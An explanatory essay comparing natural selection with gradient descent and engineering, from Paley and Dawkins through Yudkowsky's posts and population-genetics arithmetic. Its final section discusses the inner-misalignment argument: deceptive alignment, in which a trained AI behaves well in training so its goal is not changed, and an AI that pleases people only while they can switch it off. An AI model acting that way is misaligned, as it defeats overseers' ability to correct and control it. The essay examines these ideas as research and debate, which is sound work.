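# The Blind Watchmaker: Evolution, Gradient Descent and Engineering Compared

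## What did Dawkins mean by a blind watchmaker, and what did Yudkowsky add?

The blind watchmaker is a metaphor for natural selection, the process by which inherited traits that help organisms leave more offspring become more common over generations. The British biologist Richard Dawkins used it as the title of a 1986 book. Natural selection has produced eyes, wings and brains that look skillfully engineered, but it involves no plan. Writers on artificial intelligence later borrowed the metaphor because the usual way of training an AI system also produces intricate working machinery that nobody designed piece by piece.

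### Paley's watch

The watchmaker comes from William Paley, an English clergyman whose *Natural Theology* (1802) is the best-known statement of the argument from design. Paley imagined finding a stone on a heath, which for all he knew had lain there forever. He argued that he could not say the same of a watch, because its parts fit together so exactly for their purpose that someone must have made it. He thought the same reasoning applied to living things, and wrote that the eye gives just the same proof of a maker as the telescope does.

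In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), Dawkins accepted half of Paley's argument, that living complexity needs a special explanation. He sided with Paley against an atheist philosopher who had asked him over dinner why it needed one. He also tried to make the intuition exact by defining a thing as complex if it has some quality that one could specify in advance and that chance alone would be very unlikely to produce. For example, every arrangement of aircraft scrap is equally improbable in hindsight, but almost none would fly.

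Paley got the explanation wrong. A real watchmaker plans how the parts will connect, with a future use in mind. Natural selection, in Dawkins's words, has "no vision, no foresight, no sight at all". "Blind" here means only that a change persists or disappears because of its present effect, never because of what it might lead to.

### Blind but not random

Darwin's theory relies on cumulative selection rather than random shuffling. The survivors of one round become the starting point of the next, so small improvements add up. Dawkins contrasted this with single-step selection, as when waves on a beach sort pebbles by size once and for all. Many critics of Darwin have taken blindness to mean chance, and have objected that chance could never assemble an eye. Dawkins agreed that chance could not, and used haemoglobin, the red pigment in blood, to show why. Haemoglobin consists of four chains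 of amino acids. A single chain has 146 links, and each link can be any of 20 kinds. That allows 20^146, or about 10^190, possible chains, which is too many for random shuffling to find the right one.

His weasel program shows how much difference this makes. The target is a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, which has 28 characters including spaces. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27^28 possible strings of that length, or about 10^40. Dawkins estimated that his computer, typing at random, would need about 10^30 years to hit the target. He then changed the program so that it started with a random string, copied it repeatedly with occasional errors, and bred the next generation from the copy closest to the target, however slight its advantage. The phrase was nearly readable after 30 generations and complete after 43. Two more runs took 64 and 41 generations.

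The program is faster because it keeps partial successes. A monkey that types 27 characters correctly and one wrongly has to start again, whereas the breeding phrase keeps the 27. A copy can still lose a correct letter, but a sibling that kept the letter will usually beat it. The program therefore works on 28 small problems at once, each with 27 possible answers, instead of one problem with 10^40 possible answers. The figure of 43 makes the method look slightly better than it is, because it counts generations rather than phrases, and Dawkins did not report how many copies each generation contained. At a hundred copies, 43 generations would mean 4,300 phrases, which is still tiny compared with 10^40.

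Chance still has a part, because mutation supplies the variants. Dawkins called mutation random only in the sense that it has no general bias towards what would benefit the animal; that bias comes from selection. Mutation is non-random in other ways. X-rays and certain chemicals cause it, and some genes mutate much more often than others. For example, the mutation behind one form of dwarfism arises about ten times as often as the one behind Huntington's disease. Mutation is also limited to altering the way an embryo already develops. Bats fly with modified hands, and perhaps no mammal was ever born with the beginnings of wings on its back for selection to favour or reject.

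Dawkins warned that his weasel program is misleading. The computer judged each phrase by its resemblance to a target sentence, and evolution has no such target. A string like MELDINLS IT ISWPRKE counts as progress only because someone had already chosen the final sentence. Natural selection favors a half-developed eye only if it is of some use to the animal, not because it resembles a good one.

His second program, which bred stick figures called biomorphs, had no target. A simple branching rule draws each figure, and nine numbers that serve as genes control the angles, lengths and depth of the branches. A child differs from its parent by plus or minus one in a single gene, so every figure has 18 possible children. Dawkins expected the figures to look like trees, but within 29 generations he had shapes like insects, and later ones like scorpions and aircraft. He pointed out that a person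 chose which figures bred, so the program modelled artificial selection, like the breeding of dogs or roses. To model natural selection, he would have needed to simulate a world of predators and prey in which a figure's shape determined whether it lived, and he thought that was probably beyond his programming ability. Natural selection has neither the first program's target nor the second's human selector, but both programs show how far small steps can go once they accumulate.

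### Engineers and tinkerers

If selection works without a plan, its products should differ from those of engineering, meaning deliberate design by an agent that can plan ahead, change several parts at once and start afresh. The French biologist François Jacob drew this contrast in *Evolution and Tinkering* (1977), nine years before Dawkins's book. He wrote that an engineer foresees the product and has materials and machines made for the job, and that a good engineer comes close to the best that the technology of the time allows. He compared evolution to a tinkerer who makes something workable out of string, bits of wood and old cardboard.

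Jacob took one of his examples, the lung, from the biologist Ernst Mayr. Some freshwater fish living in stagnant pools with too little oxygen began swallowing air and absorbing oxygen through the wall of the gullet. A larger surface absorbed more, so fish with pouches in the gullet did better, and over time the pouches became lungs. Each enlargement helped the fish breathe in the pools, whatever use lungs later had on land. Jacob also compared the human brain, with its newer cortex on top of older emotional centres, to a jet engine fitted to an old horse cart. Neuroscientists have since largely abandoned that layered picture of the brain, but the lung example doesn't depend on it.

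In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), Dawkins wrote that the designers of the first jet engine began with a clean drawing board. If they had been forced to start from a propeller engine and change it one nut, screw or rivet at a time, with the aircraft able to fly at every stage and each version better than the last, the result would have been "a weird contraption indeed", and so, Dawkins concluded, one may wonder that animals work at all. The real engineers could work through a long series of drawings and prototypes that flew worse than a propeller plane, or not at all, because they expected to end up with something better.

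In nature, a new version doesn't always have to beat its predecessor. Mutations that make no difference to the organism can spread by chance, and some of them make later improvements possible. Jacob described an important case, in which a gene is duplicated by accident. One copy keeps doing the old job, while the other can collect mutations more or less freely and may gain a new function.

Another objection is that real engineers are less far-sighted than Jacob made them. Calcott (2014), in *Engineering and evolvability*, observed that software engineers seldom start afresh. They modify old code without knowing what features later versions will need, and their programs end up with vestigial parts and haphazard structure, much as organisms do. This is a fair correction, but engineers can still act on a guess about the future, even a poor one, and do the work in advance. In one of Calcott's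 own examples, programmers often "refactor" code, rewriting it without changing what the program does, usually to make some later change easier. A neutral mutation can also make a later change easier, but it does not spread for that reason.

### Can evolution get better at evolving?

Dawkins himself made the main qualification to the image, in an appendix he added in 1991. He had tried other drawing rules for the biomorphs, but with most of them the figures degenerated or got stuck, however carefully he bred them. He then extended the original rule with genes for symmetry and for segmentation (the repetition of a body unit, as in a centipede), and a much wider range of forms appeared. Dawkins conjectured that something similar had happened in the history of life. The first segmented animals may have been no better at surviving than their rivals, but their descendants could diversify in ways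 that their rivals' could not. Over long periods, lineages that were good at evolving would replace the others. Biologists call this capacity evolvability.

The biomorphs are limited evidence for it. Dawkins used his knowledge of zoology to write the segmentation genes into the program. The experiment shows that some ways of building a body leave more room for evolution than others, but Dawkins found the better one by planning. Biologists have since tried to identify what makes an organism evolvable. Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart, whose theory Calcott summarises, looked for properties that make mutations less often lethal and their results more varied, and that reduce the number of mutations a useful change requires.

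The computer scientist Richard Watson has taken the idea furthest. In *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016), he and the biologist Eörs Szathmáry argued that evolution and learning share formal principles. On their account, the interactions between genes can come to store regularities of past environments, much as the connections in a neural network store regularities of its training examples. New mutations then tend to produce the kinds of variation that worked before. A learner that has grasped the pattern in old examples can often handle new ones, and an evolving population may similarly be able to handle new environments.

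Evolvability comes from past selection and involves no foresight. Body plans that varied in useful ways left more descendants, and that way of varying stays useful as long as the future resembles the past. The process never represents a future environment or accepts a loss now to prepare for one. Evolvability does change the picture of mutation as a blind guess, because after a few billion years of selection, a random error in a genome may be much more likely to produce something workable than a random error in an arbitrary machine.

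### "An Alien God"

In November 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of advanced AI, took up the same theme in a blog post, *An Alien God*. He asked what sort of creator we would infer from living things if we had not already decided on the answer.

Yudkowsky began by noting that people can fully accept Darwin and still mistakenly treat evolution as a general source of purpose in nature. Some people, as the biologist George Williams had noted, suppose that rattlesnakes grow rattles for the benefit of passers-by. But a gene for a better rattle spreads only if the rattle causes more copies of that gene to exist in the next generation of snakes. No outside agent (Yudkowsky called it an "Evolution Fairy") surveys nature and promotes the genes that would be a good idea. A gene can also spread by helping its carrier's relatives, who may have copies of it. A full sibling shares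 half of one's genes, so if a gene leads its carrier to give up one unit of resources and a brother thereby gains three, copies of the gene gain one and a half units on average for the one they lose. An organism's inclusive genetic fitness is its success in passing on copies of its genes, including through its effect on the reproduction of relatives.

Evolution is many separate processes. Fox genes compete with other fox genes and rabbit genes with other rabbit genes, so foxes become good at catching rabbits while rabbits become good at escaping foxes. A designer would not give a toaster oven one part to bring electricity to the coils and another to keep it away. Yudkowsky joked that the evidence favours many gods working against each other over a single god, and a reader of the original post replied that David Hume had already made the point in the eighteenth century.

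The cruelty of nature has the same source. Ichneumon wasps paralyse caterpillars so that their larvae can eat them alive, though anaesthetising the caterpillars too would take the wasps almost no extra effort. Old elephants starve when their last teeth fall out, though a quick death would not reduce the number of their descendants. Neither an anaesthetic nor a quick death has evolved, because neither would leave more copies of any gene, and nobody directs the process who could be asked to prevent the suffering. This indifference to pain is distinct from blindness, because a process with foresight could still take no account of pain.

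Yudkowsky illustrated evolution's lack of foresight with the vertebrate retina, as Jacob and Dawkins had. The light-sensitive cells in a human eye face away from the light, unlike those in an octopus eye. Their nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a hole in it, which causes the blind spot. An engineer could turn the cells round and reroute the nerves in a single revision, but no single mutation can do both. An animal with only half of the change would be blind, so the gene would die out however good the finished design might be. Dawkins was more guarded about this example, offering his historical explanation as a bet and allowing that the backward wiring probably does little harm to the image.

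Yudkowsky used taste as an example of a design suited to conditions that no longer exist. An engineer would have made food taste good in proportion to the body's present need for it, so that lettuce became delicious to someone overweight or short of vitamins. Human ancestors were reliably short of calories, so genes for loving calories spread, and people still have them in places where food is plentiful. Another reader objected that the body creates cravings for nutrients it lacks. Physiologists have documented at least one such craving, the appetite for salt in animals short of sodium, so the example is too sweeping. Still, animals faced sodium shortages repeatedly in the past, and selection can equip them for recurring problems of that kind.

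The god of the title is Azathoth, the "blind idiot God" at the centre of the universe in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. Yudkowsky noted that evolution has many of the attributes of a god. It has no body, is present throughout living nature, is billions of years old, and made us. But it has no mind, the things it makes work against one another, and it is not kind. The word "alien" is also a useful warning for people who try to predict what evolution would produce. They tend to start from an improvement they would like to see, then look for a reason why it would raise fitness. Selection does not work in that order, so their predictions fail.

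Yudkowsky ends the post glad to have a creator he can outwit. Humans can plan and can change many parts together, while natural selection can do neither and is extremely slow. His point is sound about planning but less convincing about invention. Calcott describes the foot of the gecko, which clings to walls with about 6.5 million tiny hairs, each held by weak forces between molecules. By one calculation, a single gecko's hairs could support two people. Engineers learned to make adhesives of this kind by studying geckos, and two of the researchers involved thought humans might never have invented the method otherwise.

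Much of *An Alien God* restates what Dawkins had written 21 years earlier, including the reply to Paley and the point that selection is not random. Both authors quote the biologist Jacques Monod's quip that everybody thinks he understands evolution. Dawkins wrote that Darwin made it possible to be "an intellectually fulfilled atheist", and Yudkowsky, apparently echoing him, refers to "intellectually unfulfilled atheists" before Darwin. The post never names Dawkins, but it cites Williams's *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), which is also in Dawkins's bibliography, so some of the overlap may come from shared reading.

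Dawkins set out to explain how there can be design without a designer. Yudkowsky took that as settled and added an interest in what evolution is like as a designer. He described it as an optimization process, something that reliably produces certain outcomes whether or not it has a mind, and stressed how little its workings resemble human thought or kindness. His post makes no argument about AI, but if evolution is one example of a powerful, mindless optimizer, it is natural to look for others, and neural network training is an obvious candidate.

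A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers usually train one by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). A computer runs the network on a small sample of data and estimates how a slight change in each parameter would affect the loss, a number that measures how badly the network performs its task. It then moves all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the procedure many times with new samples. Engineers choose the data and the loss, but nobody designs the mechanisms that form in the parameters, and each small step depends on its immediate effect on the loss.

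## Is gradient descent as blind as natural selection?

Gradient descent has no more foresight than natural selection, but it uses far better information about the effects of small changes. An SGD program calculates which way to move every parameter before it moves any of them, whereas variants in a population arise by chance and then succeed or fail. Even so, very similar equations describe the two processes.

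### Two update rules

SGD repeats one rule:

new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient of the loss

The gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly and the others stayed the same. Suppose a network has two parameters, 3 and 5, with slopes of 2 and −1. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent changes the parameters to 2.8 and 5.1.

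In the 1970s the evolutionary biologist Russell Lande worked out a similar rule for how a population's average traits change over one generation:

change in mean traits = genetic covariance matrix × gradient of log mean fitness

This gradient measures how steeply the logarithm of average fitness would rise with each trait. There is no minus sign because selection raises fitness, while training lowers loss. The genetic covariance matrix is a table of how much inherited variation each trait has and how closely the traits vary together. Suppose the depth and length of a bird's beak each have a genetic variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.5 because birds with genes for deep beaks tend to have genes for long ones. If the gradient is 0.1 for depth and zero for length, average depth rises by 0.1 and average length by 0.05, although length does not affect survival. A trait with no inherited variation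 does not respond to selection, however steep the gradient.

Gradient descent and natural selection both use only the slopes at the present position, so both are blind in Dawkins's sense. Chance can still move either one through a region of higher loss or lower fitness, because SGD estimates its slopes from samples of the data, with small errors each time, and gene frequencies drift at random in any finite population. Many training programs also use momentum, which adds part of the previous steps to the next one, but this uses past slopes and requires no foresight.

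### When are they the same process?

In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, Frank (2025) traced both rules to the Price equation, which the American geneticist George Price published in 1970. It splits the change in a population's average trait into a part that arises because some individuals leave more copies than others and a part that arises because traits change between parent and offspring. Frank used it to derive a general form for learning rules: a force, usually the gradient, multiplied by a "metric" that rescales movement in each direction, plus a bias such as momentum, plus noise. In Lande's equation the metric is the covariance matrix, which arises naturally. In plain SGD it is the step size, and in Adam, a popular refinement of SGD, the program adjusts it for each parameter using past gradients.

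Frank's law helps show which parts of natural selection correspond to which parts of gradient descent. It is weak evidence that evolved and trained systems will resemble each other, because it also covers Newton's method for finding the minimum of a function and Bayes' rule for revising probabilities. Frank presents the law as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis.

The AI safety researcher Oly Sourbut proved something narrower, that a simplified version of natural selection is a kind of SGD. In Sourbut's basic model a parent has two offspring, and the fitter one has the better chance of becoming the next parent. The proof assumes that:

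- fitness depends on the genome alone, by a rule that never changes;
- the genome is a list of continuous numbers with a fixed length;
- mutations are equally likely in every direction;
- mutations are vanishingly small;
- the population never exceeds two;
- genes never mix, either through sex or by transfer between organisms.

Under these conditions, every possible mutation has an equally likely opposite, and selection favours whichever of the two increases fitness. Over many generations, movements in other directions cancel out, so the average step is along the fitness gradient.

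Real populations break most or all of these conditions. DNA is a string of four letters that can grow or shrink, some mutations are much more common than others, and a single mutation can be lethal. Sourbut showed that the last two conditions are unnecessary. A large, interbreeding population also follows the gradient on average, as long as every mutation eventually either spreads to everyone or disappears, which rules out a species splitting in two. If mutations are more likely in some directions, the result is a biased form of SGD.

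The assumption of fixed fitness is harder to give up. A fox's fitness depends on the rabbits around it, and a trait's value can depend on how common it already is. For example, where males are scarce, parents who produce sons have more grandchildren, but the advantage fades as sons become common. Self-play, in which an AI system trains against copies of itself, is a closer match for this.

Evolutionary algorithms are computer programs that search by mutation and selection. In *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic found that a class of these algorithms matches SGD in certain limits.

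Sourbut's equivalence, where it holds, applies only to the average direction of movement. When mutations are tiny, two siblings are almost equally fit, so the choice between them is nearly random and any single step is nearly all noise. Engineers can reduce the noise in SGD by using a larger sample of data for each step.

### How fast a good gene spreads

Yudkowsky put numbers on the slowness of selection in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007), using two standard formulas from population genetics. He took a mutation with an advantage of 3%, meaning that its carriers have on average 1.03 times as many children as other members of the species. If s is the advantage (here 0.03) and N is the size of the population, then

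chance of spreading to everyone ≈ 2s

generations needed, if it does spread ≈ 2 ln(N) / s

The mutation therefore has about a 6% chance of spreading. If it does, it takes about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, and only 875 to spread through one five times as large, because the number of carriers grows exponentially.

Most good mutations disappear while they are still rare. If each carrier passes on a random number of copies, averaging 1.03, the first carrier passes on none about 36% of the time. The same mutation can happen again, but Yudkowsky estimated that this might take a hundred generations in a population of a million. If each occurrence has a 6% chance of spreading through the population, it would take about 17 occurrences on average, or some 1,700 generations, before one did.

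Both formulas are approximations for a mutation that has a small, constant advantage and starts as a single copy in a large, freely mixing population of stable size. For a mutation that gave its carriers ten times as many children (s = 9), the first formula would give 18, which is impossible for a probability. The geneticist Motoo Kimura derived a more exact formula, (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns)), which gives 5.8% for Yudkowsky's example and never exceeds 1.

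The formulas also make evolution look slower than it often is, because they follow one new gene at a time. In a sexual population, many genes can spread at once, and selection can act on variants that are already common and so unlikely to be lost by chance. Average traits can then shift within a few generations, as Lande's equation describes.

The slowness of natural selection matters most for adaptations whose parts depend on one another. Yudkowsky imagined a gene B that gives a 5% advantage, but only to organisms that also have gene A. While 1% of the population has A, the average advantage of B is 0.05% and its chance of spreading is 0.1%, so in practice B is unlikely to spread until A is common. Like natural selection, SGD cannot add one part in preparation for another that does not exist yet. But it adjusts all the existing parts at every step, and the slope for each part depends on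 the current values of all the others.

Yudkowsky's best-known figure for the speed of evolution comes from a different post and has not held up. The day after the fixation arithmetic, he published *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), which argued that if half of each generation fails to breed, the gene pool can gain at most one bit of information (the answer to one yes-or-no question) per generation. From this he calculated that mammals could protect at most 25 megabytes of meaningful DNA from copying errors. His own simulation failed to confirm the result, and he added a notice advising readers not to cite it. According to the LessWrong wiki, his mistake was to assume that each death removes one harmful mutation. Organisms with many harmful mutations are more likely to die, so one death can remove several.

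The one-bit limit, which Yudkowsky took from earlier work, is also too strict as a general rule. The older limits came from models that left out chance. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) measures information by how far selection moves a population from where mutation and chance alone would take it. It proves that the gain per generation cannot exceed the number of parents drawn multiplied by a measure of how unequally individuals reproduce. If the fitter half of an asexual population of 100,000 does all the breeding, that measure is one bit, and the limit is 100,000 bits.

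Real populations may stay far below this ceiling because strong selection is inefficient. Yudkowsky noted that species do not appear to gain thousands of bits per generation. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to his and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), still asserts that human ancestors could gain only a handful of bits per generation from selection. That may be roughly true in practice, but it is not a mathematical law.

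### A search over a thousand numbers

A small example shows how much the slopes help. Suppose we want to adjust 1,000 numbers to make the sum of their squares as small as possible. The sum is smallest when they are all zero. The slope for a number x is 2x, so a gradient step of size ½ changes x to x − ½ × 2x, which is zero. All 1,000 numbers therefore reach the minimum in one step, wherever they started.

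A method based on mutation and selection adds a small random amount to every number, keeps the new list if its sum of squares is lower, and otherwise goes back to the old one. With 1,000 numbers to change, nearly every random direction is almost at right angles to the direct route. Small mutations therefore make little progress, and large ones usually increase the sum.

A short calculation gives the best size for the mutations. Let R be the distance from the minimum and n be how many numbers there are, and give each random change a typical size of sR/n, where s is now a setting to tune. A trial then shortens the distance by a fraction of about (sz − s²/2)/n, where z is a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When this is negative, the program rejects the mutation and gains nothing. The average gain per trial is largest, at about 0.2/n, when s is about 1.22, and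 about 27% of trials then succeed. With n = 1,000, each halving of the distance takes about 3,400 trials.

*Convergence Rate of the (1+1)-Evolution Strategy with Success-Based Step-Size Adaptation* (Morinaga, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2021) shows the same dependence on 1/n for an algorithm of this kind that tunes its own mutation size. With ten times as many parameters, the algorithm therefore needs about ten times as many trials, while gradient descent still needs one step. A gradient step takes more computation than a trial, but only a few times as much with backpropagation, the standard way to calculate the slopes of a neural network, however many parameters there are. A large population also runs many trials in parallel, so 3,400 trials need not take 3,400 generations.

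The sum of squares is an easy case for gradient descent because it is a perfectly round bowl. The steepest way down points straight at the bottom, and the same step size works in every direction. For a stretched bowl such as x² + 100y², the slopes are 2x and 200y. Any step size above 0.01 makes y overshoot by more each time, while a step size below 0.01 shrinks x by less than 2% per step. Even with the best step size, halving the distance to the bottom can take about 35 steps. Morinaga and colleagues showed that stretching the bowl also slows mutation and selection.

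In *Additive drift is all you need*, Glasmachers defends bowl-shaped test functions because smooth functions look roughly like bowls near a minimum, but lists features the round bowl lacks, including multiple minima, plateaus and noise. The loss of a real network can have all of these. On a plateau, the slopes are zero and give no direction. There is also no slope for a change that comes in whole units, such as an extra layer in a network or an extra pair of legs. Mutation and selection can still test changes like these.

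### Genes that grow a brain

The two processes also differ in what they change. Selection can alter a brain only by altering the genes that grow it. The human genome has about 3 billion DNA letters, each one of four kinds, so it can hold at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Hledík and colleagues think it probably holds far less, because much of the sequence is partly random. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons. Even if the genome held the full 6 billion bits, there would be more than 10,000 connections for each bit.

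Genes therefore cannot specify each connection. They specify how to grow a brain and how experience should change it. Much of the detail comes from within-lifetime learning, and genes do not pass on what was learned to the next generation.

SGD edits the network's parameters directly, and the finished network keeps the results. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they fill about 810 gigabytes, roughly a thousand times the capacity of the human genome. The If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies supplement treats this larger capacity as the most important known difference between SGD and natural selection. SGD can store huge numbers of particular patterns, while selection has to find compact genetic instructions that happen to produce useful behaviour. This argument depends on capacity, not on the disputed limit on bits per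 generation.

The supplement also mentions an advantage that selection has over SGD. Selection can change the whole way genes build an organism, whereas SGD only sets the parameters of an architecture that engineers have already fixed.

Some researchers conclude that SGD and natural selection are the wrong pair to compare. In an answer to CuriousApe11's *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), the AI researcher Steven Byrnes wrote that evolution mostly designs a within-lifetime learning algorithm, by searching over the brain's architecture and the rewards that drive it. If so, SGD corresponds to learning in the brain, and selection to engineers' work on architectures and training methods. Byrnes acknowledged that others, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, give less weight to learning. The comparison between SGD and selection is more accurate if more of the brain's abilities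 are inborn.

### Are developers more like breeders?

Nobody chooses the direction of natural selection, whereas people with foresight oversee every training run, even though SGD itself has none. They choose the data and the loss, and they test the network at intervals. If a run goes wrong, they can stop it, go back to an earlier saved copy or start again with a different loss.

For this reason the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), called natural selection a "relatively weak analogy" for training and suggested animal breeding instead. He imagined breeding humans for friendliness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), and thought they would quite likely show both traits across the current range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans ran the programme carefully, he thought it might break down only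 far beyond present human abilities. Nobody has run this experiment, so these are intuitions, and Christiano said he gave most of his points without argument.

A later blog post, *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, cites dogs as evidence. People bred dogs to live among humans, and many breeds now hardly ever attack anyone unprompted. The post also argues that SGD should give developers finer control than breeders have, because breeders must wait for a useful variant to appear.

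Breeding also shows that selecting for one trait can bring another with it. People bred pugs and bulldogs for flat faces and got dogs that struggle to breathe. The covariance matrix in Lande's equation describes how selection on one trait also changes any trait that shares its genetic variation. Breeders at least start with an animal whose body and social instincts they know. A new network starts as random numbers, so there is less reason to expect its untested properties to be familiar. But developers can specify what they want with billions of examples, which no breeder could do. It is hard to know which examples would produce the right behaviour in situations that the training did not cover.

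Developers also watch less closely than breeders do. A breeder sees every animal before deciding whether to breed from it. In a large training run, a program calculates the loss, and nobody looks at most of the examples. Developers can read the value of every parameter, but they only partly understand what the parameters do together.

Training is closer to breeding than to natural selection in the way Christiano cared about, because people set the target and can change it. It differs from both in how changes arise, because breeding and natural selection depend on chance variation. Developers' foresight is also limited by their tests. They can often train away a flaw once they find it, but SGD will not remove a flaw that has no effect on the loss.

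## Does human evolution predict that trained AIs will want the wrong things?

Human evolution shows that a blind optimizer can produce a mind that does not want what the optimizer favoured. It is a poor guide to how often this will happen in AI training, or how badly, and experiments on AI systems are now better evidence on both. The argument from evolution goes like this:

1. Natural selection favoured whatever genes raised inclusive genetic fitness.
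2. Humans evolved to want food, sex, status, children and much else, but not fitness itself. In ancestral conditions, people who wanted these things tended to leave more descendants.
3. When humans became clever enough to change their conditions, their desires and their fitness came apart. For example, they invented contraception.
4. So a blind optimizer need not produce a mind that wants what the optimizer favours.
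5. SGD is also a blind optimizer. An AI may therefore come to want something that merely went along with a low loss in training, and may do harm in pursuing it once conditions change.

### A thousand shards

Yudkowsky set out the human part of the argument in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), eleven days after *An Alien God*. He asked why evolution had not made creatures that care only about fitness. Such a creature would eat because it knew that starving would stop it reproducing, and it would give up sweets as soon as they harmed its chances of reproducing. Yudkowsky thought such a creature was possible in principle.

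Yudkowsky's explanation is that rewards evolved long before reasoning. An animal that eats sugary food in autumn can store fat, survive the winter, mate in spring and have offspring in summer. Early brains could not have worked this out, but they did not have to, because genes made sugar taste good. When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get the rewards they already had. An engineer could have replaced all those rewards with one explicit goal, but natural selection cannot rebuild a whole system at once. Selection for fitness alone had therefore produced many separate desires, which Yudkowsky called "a thousand shards of desire". He valued these desires and was glad to have them.

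He also noted that nobody had the concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century, so ancestral brains contained no such concept for selection to turn into a goal. Language models, by contrast, learn from human text what people mean by honesty and kindness. That might make it easier to train them to be honest and kind, though a model can understand a value without holding it. The online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies compares this to predicting what a drunk person will say without getting drunk.

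### From a risk to a prediction

Evan Hubinger and four colleagues gave the argument its standard vocabulary in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They called a trained network a mesa-optimizer if it is itself an optimizer, meaning it searches for ways to achieve some goal. Humans are mesa-optimizers in this sense, produced by natural selection. Inner alignment is the problem of getting a trained system to have the goal its developers trained it on, rather than another goal that scored well in training. Hubinger and his colleagues did not think every network was a mesa-optimizer, and they spent much of the paper asking which tasks and training methods make one likely.

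An AI system with the wrong goal might understand that it is in training and behave well so that SGD does not change that goal. This is called deceptive alignment, and it has no close parallel in human evolution. Human ancestors did not know about natural selection, so they could not have tried to keep it from changing what they wanted.

Yudkowsky and Soares went much further in their 2025 book, writing that a mature AI's preferences would be "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however developers trained it (quoted in Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*). Human history cannot support a claim that strong, because one species can show that something is possible but not that it nearly always happens.

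Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that many goals would lead an AI to act friendly in training, and that most of them would turn out badly if a powerful AI pursued them. Barnett and colleagues replied that the same reasoning would lead us to suspect a coworker who brings in homemade cookies of trying to poison us, since there are many possible motives for sharing food. We can't learn much from counting possible goals unless we also know which ones SGD is likely to find.

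### Was fitness ever the target?

The writer Kaj Sotala disputed the first step. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), he imagined breeding moths for pale wings. At the start, 60% of the copies of a colour gene are the pale version. All of the palest moths breed, but only some of the darker ones do. Each pale copy leaves 45 copies in the next generation and each dark copy leaves 32.5, so the pale version's share rises to 67.5%. These fitness figures measure how strongly the breeder favours pale wings, and it would be strange to conclude from them that the breeder was aiming at fitness.

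In nature, the favoured trait can also change. Dark moths spread in English cities blackened by soot, because birds found them harder to see, and pale moths returned when the pollution fell. Sotala therefore thought it misleading to treat fitness as the one thing evolution trained humans on. Selection favoured people who wanted to have sex, have children and look after them, and most people still want these things. He cited a study in which only 22% of people had no children and wanted none.

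Sotala added that people limited their families long before modern contraception. Among the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, anthropologists recorded 54 infanticides in 141 births. He argued that human desires have stayed much the same while human abilities have grown enormously, and took this as weak evidence that an AI trained consistently on one goal would keep it.

A commenter agreed with most of the biology but thought the analogy still held. Selection favours whichever colour helps moths survive and reproduce, so reproduction is a better description of its target than any colour. More importantly, the argument doesn't require new desires, because the same desires can lead to different behaviour when circumstances change. Suppose an AI wants something odd, and pleases people only because they would otherwise switch it off. If people lose that power, the AI still has the same desire but no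 longer has a reason to please them.

Sotala then accepted the weaker claim that behaviour may depart from its original purpose by some unknown amount when conditions change, but denied that human history shows it will become unrecognisable. The commenter replied that the case for inner misalignment needed only the weaker claim. That claim is enough to justify caution, but the prediction in Yudkowsky and Soares's book also depends on the size of the departure. The human evidence on this is mixed, because most people still want children, while birth rates in many countries have fallen too low to replace the population.

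### Two training runs

The AI researcher Quintin Pope objected to the fifth step. People who use the analogy often treat humans as a system that evolution trained in the ancestral environment and then deployed in the modern one. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope pointed out that no living person was trained in the ancestral environment. Every brain starts afresh and learns from its own experience and rewards. Ancestral and modern humans are separate training runs on different data, so it is no surprise that they behave differently.

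Pope compared evolution to a car company run by "insane space clowns", whose cars explode because they have landmines for hubcaps. Other carmakers learn nothing useful from this, because they can avoid the problem by not using landmines. He thought AI developers could similarly avoid evolution's failure, because no sensible developer would shape a learning process and then leave it to run without supervision, as evolution did.

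Pope is right about individual brains, but the genes behind their rewards, including the love of sugar, evolved in the ancestral environment. The remaining mismatch is between fitness and the brain's rewards. The nearest parallel in AI is a developer who chooses a reward that only roughly matches what they want. Hubinger and his colleagues would call that a failure of outer alignment, the problem of choosing the right training goal.

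Developers also release AI systems into situations that their training did not cover. They have to worry about how training carries over to those situations, regardless of what happened in human evolution. Pope argued that evolution gives no evidence about how serious this problem will be.

### Do you get what you train for?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, think a child's upbringing is a better comparison than natural selection. Like Byrnes, they compare SGD with within-lifetime learning. They argue that SGD's results should be much easier to predict than evolution's because SGD changes the network itself, and they conclude that "you do get what you train for". For example, a child raised where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably come to condemn it too.

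In a line-by-line response, the LessWrong user S.K. gave extramarital sex as a counterexample. Many people have affairs despite growing up in societies that condemn them. An adulterer may still sincerely believe that adultery is wrong, so the example does not refute everything that Barnett and colleagues said. But they claimed that training predicts conduct as well as beliefs, and conduct matters most if an AI is powerful.

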